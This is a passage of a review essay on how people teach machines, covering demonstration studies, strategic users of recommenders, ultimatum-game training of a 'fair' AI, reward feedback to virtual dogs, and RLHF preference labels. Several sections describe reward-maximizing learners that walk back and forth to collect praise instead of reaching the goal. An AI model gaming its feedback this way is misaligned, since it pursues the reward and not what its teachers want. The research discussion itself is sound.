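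One group got no other feedback. A second group also found out after each round whether the robot had learned anything. In the third group, a language model compared the participant's description with the concepts the robot had learned, and an on-screen "supervisor" gave feedback based on the mismatch. (The paper's formula for the mismatch divides by the number of concepts the robot learned. One of the paper's own examples works only if it divides by the number the teacher intended, so it isn't clear which version the participants' feedback used.)

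The third group taught an average of 10.5 of the 13 concepts, compared with 9.5 for the second group and 8.9 for the first, which received no extra feedback. The third group's advantage over the first is fairly clear (t(98) = 2.78). Its advantage over the second is barely significant on the one-sided test that Richter and colleagues used (t(98) = 1.66), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10.

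The robot could learn by accident, which makes the score of 8.9 less impressive. The paper's examples suggest that the concepts include the nine individual colors, shapes and sizes, plus three rules for "all different". If so, someone who placed tokens at random for 25 rounds would teach the robot about eight of these twelve concepts. Many people without extra feedback may therefore have had little idea how the robot learned.

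On a five-point scale, participants in all three groups mostly disagreed that they had a correct idea of how the robot learned, and the most successful group had the lowest average, at 2.06. Frustration averaged more than 4 in every group. Richter and colleagues take the third group's faster progress as a sign of better understanding, but acknowledge that the ratings don't show it. The feedback may have helped people avoid bad examples without explaining what was wrong with them.

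*What Do You Think I Think?* reports a similar gap between teaching well and knowing it, in a study of the learner that tracks its teacher's beliefs. The researchers recruited 35 people for in-person sessions and analyzed data from 30, each of whom taught three versions of the learner. The teacher sorted cards into two bins according to a rule, such as "red in the first bin, blue in the second, green in either". The cards also differed in shape, number and fill. A teacher who thinks only about the rule may place red cards that all happen to be diamonds, and then the learner can't tell whether color or shape matters.

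When the learner detected such a mistake, it told the teacher what she seemed to be teaching and named another possibility she had not yet ruled out. The two comparison learners could only state what they were sure or unsure of. After two-part messages, people placed more informative cards for the main learner than for either of the others (t(29) = 3.3 and 3.2). One comparison learner sent its two-part messages at the times chosen by the main learner's model, so the content of the messages must have helped as well as their timing.

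Both studies suggest that people teach a machine better when it compares what they meant to teach with what it learned. An ordinary device that silently records its owner's behavior does not make this comparison.

### When nobody asks people to teach

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, told people about a machine without asking them to teach it. They built a music player and randomly assigned 750 people to different descriptions of it. Half read that they would get personalized recommendations at the end of the study, and the other half read only that their behavior would help the researchers learn about people's musical preferences. Everyone first listened as they normally would, then read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learns.

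People who read that the algorithm mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people who read that it mainly used listening time. Because people were assigned at random, the two groups should have had similar tastes in music, but they expressed those tastes differently.

Cen and colleagues explain this with a model in which a user gets a payoff $U(Z_t, B_t)$ from responding to song $Z_t$ with behavior $B_t$. A naive user chooses the behavior with the highest payoff for the current song. A strategic user chooses her behavior to maximize the expected total over $T$ songs:

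$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

A listener may press "like" even though this adds nothing to her enjoyment of the current song, because what she does now affects which songs she hears later. If there is only one song, she behaves the same as a listener who considers only the current song. People in an assistance game have the same reason to teach, since their actions affect what the assistant does later.

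The promise of recommendations also changed people's behavior on almost every measure. This result partly fills a gap left by the gridworld experiments, which both asked people to teach and paid them for their partner's success. Here, people with a personal stake in what the machine learned behaved differently without being asked to teach it. Cen and colleagues argue that experimenter demand can't be the main explanation, partly because of this effect. People who only wanted to please the researchers would have had a similar reason to do so with or without the promise.

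In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behavior on the platforms they use in their own lives. This is some of the best evidence that people outside the laboratory try to influence what a machine learns about them. The survey doesn't show how often they do so, since someone who does it once a month could give the same answer as someone who does it with every song.

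Some of this behavior isn't teaching in the sense used in the gridworld experiments. Some participants used separate accounts for different moods, or private browsing to keep some activity out of their history. Others ignored songs or videos they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones. Skipping a song she likes may get a listener a better mix of music, but a system that interprets skips as dislikes will misread her preference.

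### Training an AI to be fair

A series of bargaining experiments suggests that people also change their choices when they learn that those choices are being used to train an AI. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had participants respond to 24 proposals for splitting $10. The researchers labeled half of the proposals as coming from a human partner and half as coming from an AI. They classed offers of $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

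In the first experiment, 110 people were told that their choices would train an AI and that they would face this AI in a later session. The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training. Those training the AI accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the printed t value). The groups did not detectably differ in their acceptance of fair offers.

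Self-interest could explain this result, because the bonus rate in the later session was three times as high. The second experiment, with 335 people in the analysis, therefore added a group whose AI would face only other participants. People in this group rejected unfair offers about as often as those training an AI for themselves. The two groups differed from the control group by about 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations.

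Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little in these experiments, however. They received 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so if each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer lost an average of only 5 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people might behave differently if more money were at stake. They also suggest that people may have trained an AI for others in the hope that others would do the same for them.

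Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, extended this work to five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. People again changed their choices to train an AI to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. The researchers then invited participants to play again, telling them their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before still behaved differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

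This persistence is hard to explain if people rejected offers only to send the machine a signal, since the signal no longer had any use. The first session may have changed what people considered acceptable, or they may have wanted to be consistent. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool also raises the possibility that the experiment brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

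The display may also have contributed. In the 2023 experiments, people who were training an AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, while the control group did not. People who feel watched may behave more fairly whether or not they are training an AI. A control group with the same webcam picture and a message such as "Offer recorded for research" would help separate the two explanations.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the AI's role to find out how much people deliberate. In three experiments, participants trained an AI to respond to proposals, and some would make proposals to the same AI in a later session. A participant who cared only about money should have accepted low offers, both to earn a little now and to teach the AI to accept her own low offers later. Instead, participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues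 conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train an AI. But a participant could also reject unfair offers after careful thought because she values fairness more than a few cents.

In at least one experiment, people did not become fairer for the sake of others. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) studied 161 students who decided how to divide points between themselves and a partner. After 30 decisions, a real learning algorithm predicted each student's next choice, and both partners were paid according to the prediction. When the training affected only the student and her partner, students chose the selfish option 70% of the time. When they knew that their choices would also help train an algorithm that decided for a future pair, they chose it 71% of the time.

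The students made fewer selfish choices when those choices could lower their own earnings. In one version, they received half of what the algorithm gave the future decision-maker, and 73% of their choices were selfish. In another, they had an even chance of receiving half of the future partner's share instead, and 59% were selfish. Self-interest accounts for part of this drop, but Klockmann and colleagues estimate that the students became more generous than their incentives alone would explain.

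These results conflict less with those of Treiman and colleagues than they seem to. All the students were training an algorithm, so the study can't show whether training itself makes people fairer. The comparison between 70% and 71% involved 34 students in each group and is compatible with a drop of about seven percentage points. The students also had more money at stake, earning about 13 euros on average. Concern for strangers who will meet an AI may be enough to change a choice worth a few cents but not one worth several euros.

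### Expressing a value clearly or expressing a different one

A gridworld teacher who circles a safe tile has the same reward function as someone who is just playing, but the circling makes that function easier to infer. A person who normally accepts a $3 offer but rejects it when an AI is learning from her may change what the AI learns about which offers she will accept. These behaviors have opposite effects on a machine that treats choices as direct evidence of preferences.

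Suppose a machine has to learn the smallest offer a woman will accept. It is programmed to treat $2 and $4 as the only possible minimums, equally likely at first, and to assume that people follow their own minimum 80% of the time. Her real minimum is $2, and the machine records her responses to four offers of $3.

| What she does | Offers accepted | Machine's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Just plays, with one lapse | 3 of 4 | 94% sure that her minimum is $2 |
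| Takes care to show her real minimum | 4 of 4 | 99.6% sure that her minimum is $2 |
| Rejects the offers to teach fairness | 0 of 4 | 99.6% sure that her minimum is $4 |

In the last case, more observations would only make the machine more confident in the wrong answer. A pedagogic learner would probably do no better, because it would take the rejections as a deliberate signal of her real minimum.

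Whether this error matters depends on what the AI is used for. If it will make offers to other people, as in the 2023 experiments, it has learned what she wanted it to do, which is to offer at least $4. If it will bargain on her behalf, it will turn down money that she would have accepted, because her choices while training it are poor evidence of how she behaves herself.

Participants in the 2023 study may have been making their existing minimum clearer or raising it. Someone making it clearer would more consistently reject offers below it and accept offers above it. The first experiment is compatible with this, since only acceptance of unfair offers fell. In the second, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers than the control group, and the difference appeared to come from offers of $4. This looks more like raising the minimum.

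Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, modeled the longer-term effects of users' strategic behavior on a platform that learns from them. They found that such behavior can help the platform in the short term, but corrupts its data and eventually makes it worse at predicting what would happen if it changed its algorithm. The music experiment suggests why. A platform that learns from "likes" may get many of them because users know they matter. If it switches to learning from listening time, users may press "like" less often, although their tastes haven't changed.

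Treiman and colleagues found that people who had trained an AI kept their new behavior even after the researchers told them the training was over. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a designer who wants to measure people's ordinary choices would need data from before the training or from people who had never taken part in it.

### Robots that copy their teachers

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without inferring what the demonstrator wants. Cakmak and Lopes distinguish inverse reinforcement learning from direct policy learning, in which the robot models which action the demonstrator takes in each situation. A robot trained this way learns the demonstrator's detours as part of the task.

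Suppose ten people each record a demonstration of a robot arm putting a cup on a shelf, and four of them first tilt the cup to show that it is empty. A robot that imitates actions in proportion to how often it has seen them will tilt the cup about 40% of the time. An observer who knew that the four people were teaching would infer from the tilt that the cup must be empty, and would not copy the movement. The robot instead learns an unnecessary movement and may later tilt a full cup.

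Anyone who collects demonstrations for such a robot therefore has good reason to ask for smooth, efficient performance, as in the Do condition. The robomimic datasets, which Mandlekar and colleagues released in 2021 as a benchmark for robots that learn from recorded demonstrations, include recordings by six operators. The researchers grouped the operators as "better", "okay" and "worse" based on how proficiently they performed the tasks, so someone could rank high without trying to be informative.

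Differences between operators in a dataset like this are therefore poor evidence of who is teaching. A slow, roundabout recording could come from a careful teacher or from someone still struggling with the controls. The gridworld experiments avoided most of this ambiguity because moving one tile at a time takes little skill. With robot arms, researchers could separate the two explanations by having each operator record half of their demonstrations after reading "complete the task efficiently" and half after reading "show the robot how to do the task".

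Researchers could then train both kinds of learner on both sets of recordings. The gridworld program that used inverse reinforcement learning did better with routes from people who were teaching, but a robot that copies actions might well do better with recordings of people doing the task efficiently. If so, telling people to "teach the robot" would help some machines learn and hinder others, and an operator who didn't know which kind she was teaching couldn't choose the right way to demonstrate.

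Cakmak and Lopes's method offers a way to avoid this conflict. Operators could perform the task efficiently every time but choose informative starting positions, such as a cup lying on its side or a nearly full shelf. The recordings would then contain no detours for the robot to copy but would still cover situations where the right action depends on what the person wants.

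## People giving rewards, corrections and preferences to machines

People can also teach a machine without performing the task themselves, by letting it act and then rewarding it, scolding it or saying which of two attempts was better. A teacher who gives this kind of evaluative feedback only has to recognize a good attempt, but she can comment only on what the machine tries. What the machine learns from her feedback depends on whether it treats a reward as a quantity to maximize or as information about what she wants.

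### Praise as payment and praise as information

A learner that treats feedback as reinforcement tries to collect as much of it as possible. If the teacher gives feedback $f_t$ after step $t$, the learner chooses its actions to maximize

$$f_0 + \gamma f_1 + \gamma^2 f_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

A learner that treats feedback as communication asks which behavior the teacher has in mind. It starts with a probability for each candidate behavior $\pi^*$ and updates it after each piece of feedback:

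$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $h$ is the history of situations $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$. Suppose the learner's model is that a teacher praises a correct step 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time. If the learner starts at even odds, one instance of praise raises its probability that the step is correct to 90%, and a second raises it to 99%. After that, it has no reason to return to the step for more praise.

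These two learners often behave identically. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used a task in which they would behave differently, to tell which kind people have in mind when they teach. A dog has to cross a three-by-three yard of tiles, from the bottom left corner to a house in the top right. The correct path goes up two tiles and then right two, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog must stay out of.

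Suppose the owner gives one point of praise for each step toward the house and does nothing when the dog steps back. The dog earns 4 points by walking straight home. If it is allowed ten steps, it can step back three times and earn 7. With no limit on steps, it can go back and forth between two tiles forever, earning a point every other step. Researchers call this a positive reward cycle. The table shows how other feedback would change the dog's total.

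| Owner's feedback | Straight home in 4 steps | Home in 10 steps, with 3 steps back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step forward, nothing for a step back | 4 | 7 |
| 1 for each step forward, −1 for each step back | 4 | 4 |
| 1 for each step forward, −2 for each step back | 4 | 1 |
| 4 for entering the house, nothing otherwise | 4 | 4 |

The owner can therefore prevent looping by cancelling the praise when the dog goes back, or by rewarding only its arrival. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a teacher who rewarded arrival and punished backward steps and visits to the garden could train both kinds of learner, so an owner who taught this way wouldn't need to know which kind her dog was.

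### How people trained virtual dogs

Real people rarely taught this way. The article reports seven experiments, with 737 Mechanical Turk workers in the analysis. In the first, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs take one step, covering every possible move on the board. After each step they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, nothing and praise, to a few treats. They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of punishment and reward to no feedback. Of the 39 people, 36 had created at least one loop that, by their own judgments, a dog would enjoy.

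One such loop goes up the path and returns through the garden. People scored each of its six steps from −1 (the strongest punishment) to 1 (the strongest reward), and their scores added up to 1.20 on average. Another 80 people used a slider with only physical feedback (such as a shock or a biscuit) or only verbal feedback. In each group, about nine in ten people created a loop.

People who see each dog take only one step can't notice a loop, so in the next two experiments they trained one dog for several days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever they did. On the eighth day it walked the loop through the garden, and 37 people gave the loop an average total reward of 0.67. In a longer version with 41 people, the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The loop's total reward was then 0.19, which isn't detectably different from zero, although people still rewarded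 the correct steps. With enough training, people may stop giving some loops a net positive reward just by praising the dog less for what it has already mastered.

In the last three experiments, with 180 people each, the learners responded to the feedback. Four programs maximized reward, and two treated feedback as information. In one experiment the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. People could generally teach all six programs to stay on the path, but they were much better at getting the learner to its goal when the program treated feedback as information. The programs that maximized reward tended to walk up and down the path collecting praise. People didn't praise them less in response, and in one experiment they gave slightly more praise to programs that could plan ahead, which were the best at collecting it this way.

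This is strong evidence that people's feedback doesn't suit a reward-maximizing learner on this board. But all seven experiments used the same four-step path, which the researchers designed so that a reasonable way of signaling would create a loop. By Yarkoni's standard, the experiments had a decent sample of participants but only one task. The participants also believed they were training dogs or a child, in a simulation, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how people train something described as a robot or an AI.

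People also communicated in different ways. In the first experiment, 15 people mostly rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction. This second group seem to have been conveying which tiles were allowed, so a learner that treated each reward as a judgment of the step would misinterpret their feedback.

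### Hints, encouragement and silence

An older study suggests that people also use rewards to hint at what a learner should do next. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video game. The trainers could send positive or negative messages at any time, and could attach a message to an object. Although the instructions described these messages as feedback, 15 of the 18 people attached rewards to the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to use it next. The program treated these hints like any other reward.

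On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most people favored positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, or that they stopped scolding it because it didn't visibly react. In a 2008 follow-up by Thomaz and Breazeal, as summarized by MacQuarrie (2012), positive and negative rewards evened out when people could direct a reward at the robot itself, which fits the idea that they had been using the ordinary channel for encouragement. The robot also learned faster when it could undo an action after a negative reward, and it needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task when people had a separate way to give hints.

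Some trainers also use a lack of feedback as a signal, so Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed algorithms that take account of the trainer's strategy. For example, suppose one trainer praises 80% of correct steps and never scolds, while another scolds 80% of incorrect steps and never praises. If a step is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chance that it was right is one in six when the first trainer is silent and five in six when the second is. A learner that can't tell the trainers apart learns nothing from their silence, so differences between teachers matter here at least as much as they do with demonstrations.

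People also judge a step by what the learner has done before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. Each worker's dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the acceptable route, which avoided the green tiles but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, workers gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8 if their dog had behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

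MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback resembles what researchers call the advantage of an action:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total to expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The advantage, $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$, is positive for an improvement and negative for a lapse. This fits the feedback people gave to the dogs that had been bad or good. But a dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, and people gave those dogs clearly negative feedback, perhaps because they were losing patience with the detour. The experiment shows that feedback depends on the learner's history, but it doesn't support this exact formula.

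### Which of these findings recur?

The number of papers again overstates the amount of independent evidence. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported early versions of some of the dog-training data, so it isn't a separate replication. Ho and Littman also worked on the 2017 experiment, and Littman and MacGlashan worked on the study of silence.

| Finding | Where it appeared | Support from other tasks or groups |
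|---|---|---|
| People reward progress in ways that allow looping | Seven experiments on one board | Other groups met similar loops in earlier machine-learning projects |
| Feedback depends on how well the learner has been doing | Two dog-training tasks | The two research teams overlap |
| People reward more than they punish | The cake-baking game | Human tutors are also reluctant to criticize, but feedback in the first dog experiment was balanced |
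| People use rewards as hints about the next action | The cake-baking game | None in the other studies described here |
| Some people use silence as a signal | One group's work on training strategies | None in the other studies described here |

The cake-baking game also complicates the finding about loops. Its robot, Sophie, maximized reward, yet 17 of the 18 people taught it the task. This may be partly because Sophie gave much less weight to later rewards. A dog one step from the house that goes back and forth forever collects $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$ times the praise for a single step. That is about 50 times if $\gamma$ is 0.99, but only 1.7 times if $\gamma$ is 0.75, the value for Sophie. At 0.75, a final reward twice the praise for a step would be enough to bring the dog home. Sophie also learned by trial and error, without planning ahead. In two of the three interactive dog experiments,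 people were clearly more successful with reward-maximizing programs of that kind. Looping is therefore a bigger danger with learners that are good at maximizing reward.

The studies also differ on how much people adapt to a learner. The dog trainers adjusted to how well the dog was doing, but not to how it interpreted their feedback. Sophie's trainers noticed that attaching a message to an object had no special effect, and many stopped doing it. People probably find it easier to notice that a signal does nothing than to work out that a learner is misreading it.

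Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys a message at no cost to the recipient to work as well as one that imposes a cost. This extends the idea of feedback as communication beyond the grid, though Ho and Cushman were again among the researchers.

### Comparing two attempts

Developers of language models often collect comparisons instead of rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees a prompt and two or more responses and says which is better. A program then looks for a reward function that makes the raters' choices likely, and the model trains to score well on it. The program has to assume something about how raters choose. The usual assumption is

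$$P(\text{rater prefers 1 to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}$$

where $u$ is whatever the rater is evaluating. For a single response, $u$ can simply be its quality. For a sequence of actions, such as an AI agent's attempt at a long task, a rater could evaluate several different things. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to steer people toward whichever one the program assumes.

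In their main task, a delivery vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose it starts three moves from the goal. In one clip it moves two steps closer, for a total of −2 points. In another it moves two steps away and picks up a coin on each step, for a total of 0. A rater who judges by the points within the clips will prefer the second clip with probability 0.88. But if the vehicle drives perfectly afterward, it will finish with 47 points after the first clip and 45 after the second, so a rater who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the first clip, also with probability 0.88. A program that assumes the wrong kind of rater could infer that coins matter more than the goal.

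Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught everyone the same point values, so that people could differ only in how they used them. They then compared several ways of influencing people's choices, and the table shows whether each one detectably moved those choices toward the target.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Target: points within the clip | Target: quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
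| The screen displayed the relevant number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned to calculate that number | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| People learned this in one game, then judged another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Only the question was different | 9 | Yes | No |

Rewording a question can change people's labels in a way its author didn't intend. The ordinary question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers also asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to direct attention to points, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to direct it to decisions. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider expected outcomes, but the answers shifted detectably toward judging the quality of decisions.

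The groups had only nine or ten people each, and the significance tests compare individual labels. If ten people judge 50 pairs each, and the correlation between labels from the same person is only 0.1, their 500 labels carry about as much information as 85 independent ones. The groups that learned to calculate a number also saw a reworded question, so the training may not account for the whole effect. The results from displaying the number are better supported, with 124 people in all, but a designer can't display it in practice without already knowing what the rater wants.

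In most of the comparisons, matching the labels to the program's assumption also helped the program learn a reward function that led to good driving. Here the designer trains the teacher to suit the machine, which is the reverse of Milli and Dragan's suggestion to build machines that are easy to teach.

The experiments with two games offer some independent support for the dog-training results, since they came from a different research group and used a different kind of feedback. People with no special training chose mostly by the quality of the decisions, and their choices fitted the decision-quality model better than the choices of people trained to count points fitted the points model. Someone who judges this way won't favor a vehicle that drives back and forth to collect coins. These results again suggest that people comment on whether a learner is doing the right thing instead of giving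 it points to add up.

### Written guidelines and disagreement

Raters of language models work from written principles, such as that a response should be helpful, honest and harmless, rather than learning a table of point values. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite Buyl and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators have substantial discretion in interpreting such principles and that their judgments often differ.

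Two raters can follow the same guideline and still prefer different responses. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers she can safely take in a day. One response gives the number on the package, and the other tells her to ask a pharmacist. A rater who prioritizes helpfulness will choose the first response, and one who worries about an overdose may choose the second.

If 60% of raters choose the number, the formula gives that response an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. The advantage would be the same if every rater were torn and chose the number 60% of the time. The pooled labels can't show whether the raters disagree with each other or are each undecided, just as the average on the three-goal grid couldn't. In either case, a model that simply maximizes the fitted reward will give the number every time.

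A company could reduce the disagreement by adding a rule, such as "give the dose if it is printed on the package." The labels would then agree more, but they would reflect the company's decision more and the raters' views less. Whether that is an improvement depends on whose preferences the model is supposed to learn. In the delivery game, the researchers could check whether a new question led to a better reward function because they had written the true one. Nobody has a true answer to check against for the painkiller question. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, drawing on D'Alonzo and colleagues (2026), describe preference modeling as a kind of survey design, in which the answers depend partly on the questions.

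### What raters know about their learner

Some conditions of the teaching experiments also hold for raters. They usually know that a machine will learn from their choices, and they are explicitly asked to judge. Their guidelines describe roughly what to convey, much as the gridworld prompts identified the safe colors for participants.

Paid raters have a weaker stake in the result than the dog trainers, who believed that their bonus depended on how well the dog performed alone. If a company pays raters by the hour, their pay doesn't depend on what the model learns, and if it pays them for agreeing with other raters, they have a reason to guess what the others will say. Raters may still care about the model's behavior, like the people who gave up money in the ultimatum game to train a fair AI.

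Raters also see much less of the learner's progress. Sophie's trainers could watch the robot improve and adjust their teaching. Someone who contributes 500 of 100,000 comparisons supplies 0.5% of the data, so even if she later uses the finished model, she can't tell what effect her labels had. But watching a learner improve doesn't necessarily show trainers whether their feedback helped. In the shorter experiment with a dog that improved on a fixed schedule, all 37 trainers rated their skill at training it above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, although their feedback had no effect.

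A rater has little room to teach. She typically can't choose the two responses she compares, and her rating conveys at most a preference between them, whereas a gridworld demonstrator could choose among many routes. She could still teach by departing from her ordinary judgment. After a morning of reading long-winded answers, for example, she might try to push the model toward brevity by picking a terse answer that leaves out something useful. The program would infer that she prefers terse answers in general.

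The 2017 dog experiment suggests that this could happen, since people rewarded a mediocre step from a bad dog and punished the same step from a good one. Comparisons may reduce the problem, because the rater can see the alternative on the screen and needs to rely less on her memory of earlier answers. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning raters to judge 20 pairs of long-winded answers or 20 pairs of terse ones, and then showing everyone the same final pair, with one answer of each kind. They would need about 390 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 60% in the share who choose the terse answer. They could also tell half of each group that a model will learn from their choices, and the other half that nobody will use their choices for training. If earlier answers affected only the raters who expected a model to learn, that would be evidence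 of teaching, while an equal effect in both halves would point to an ordinary contrast effect.
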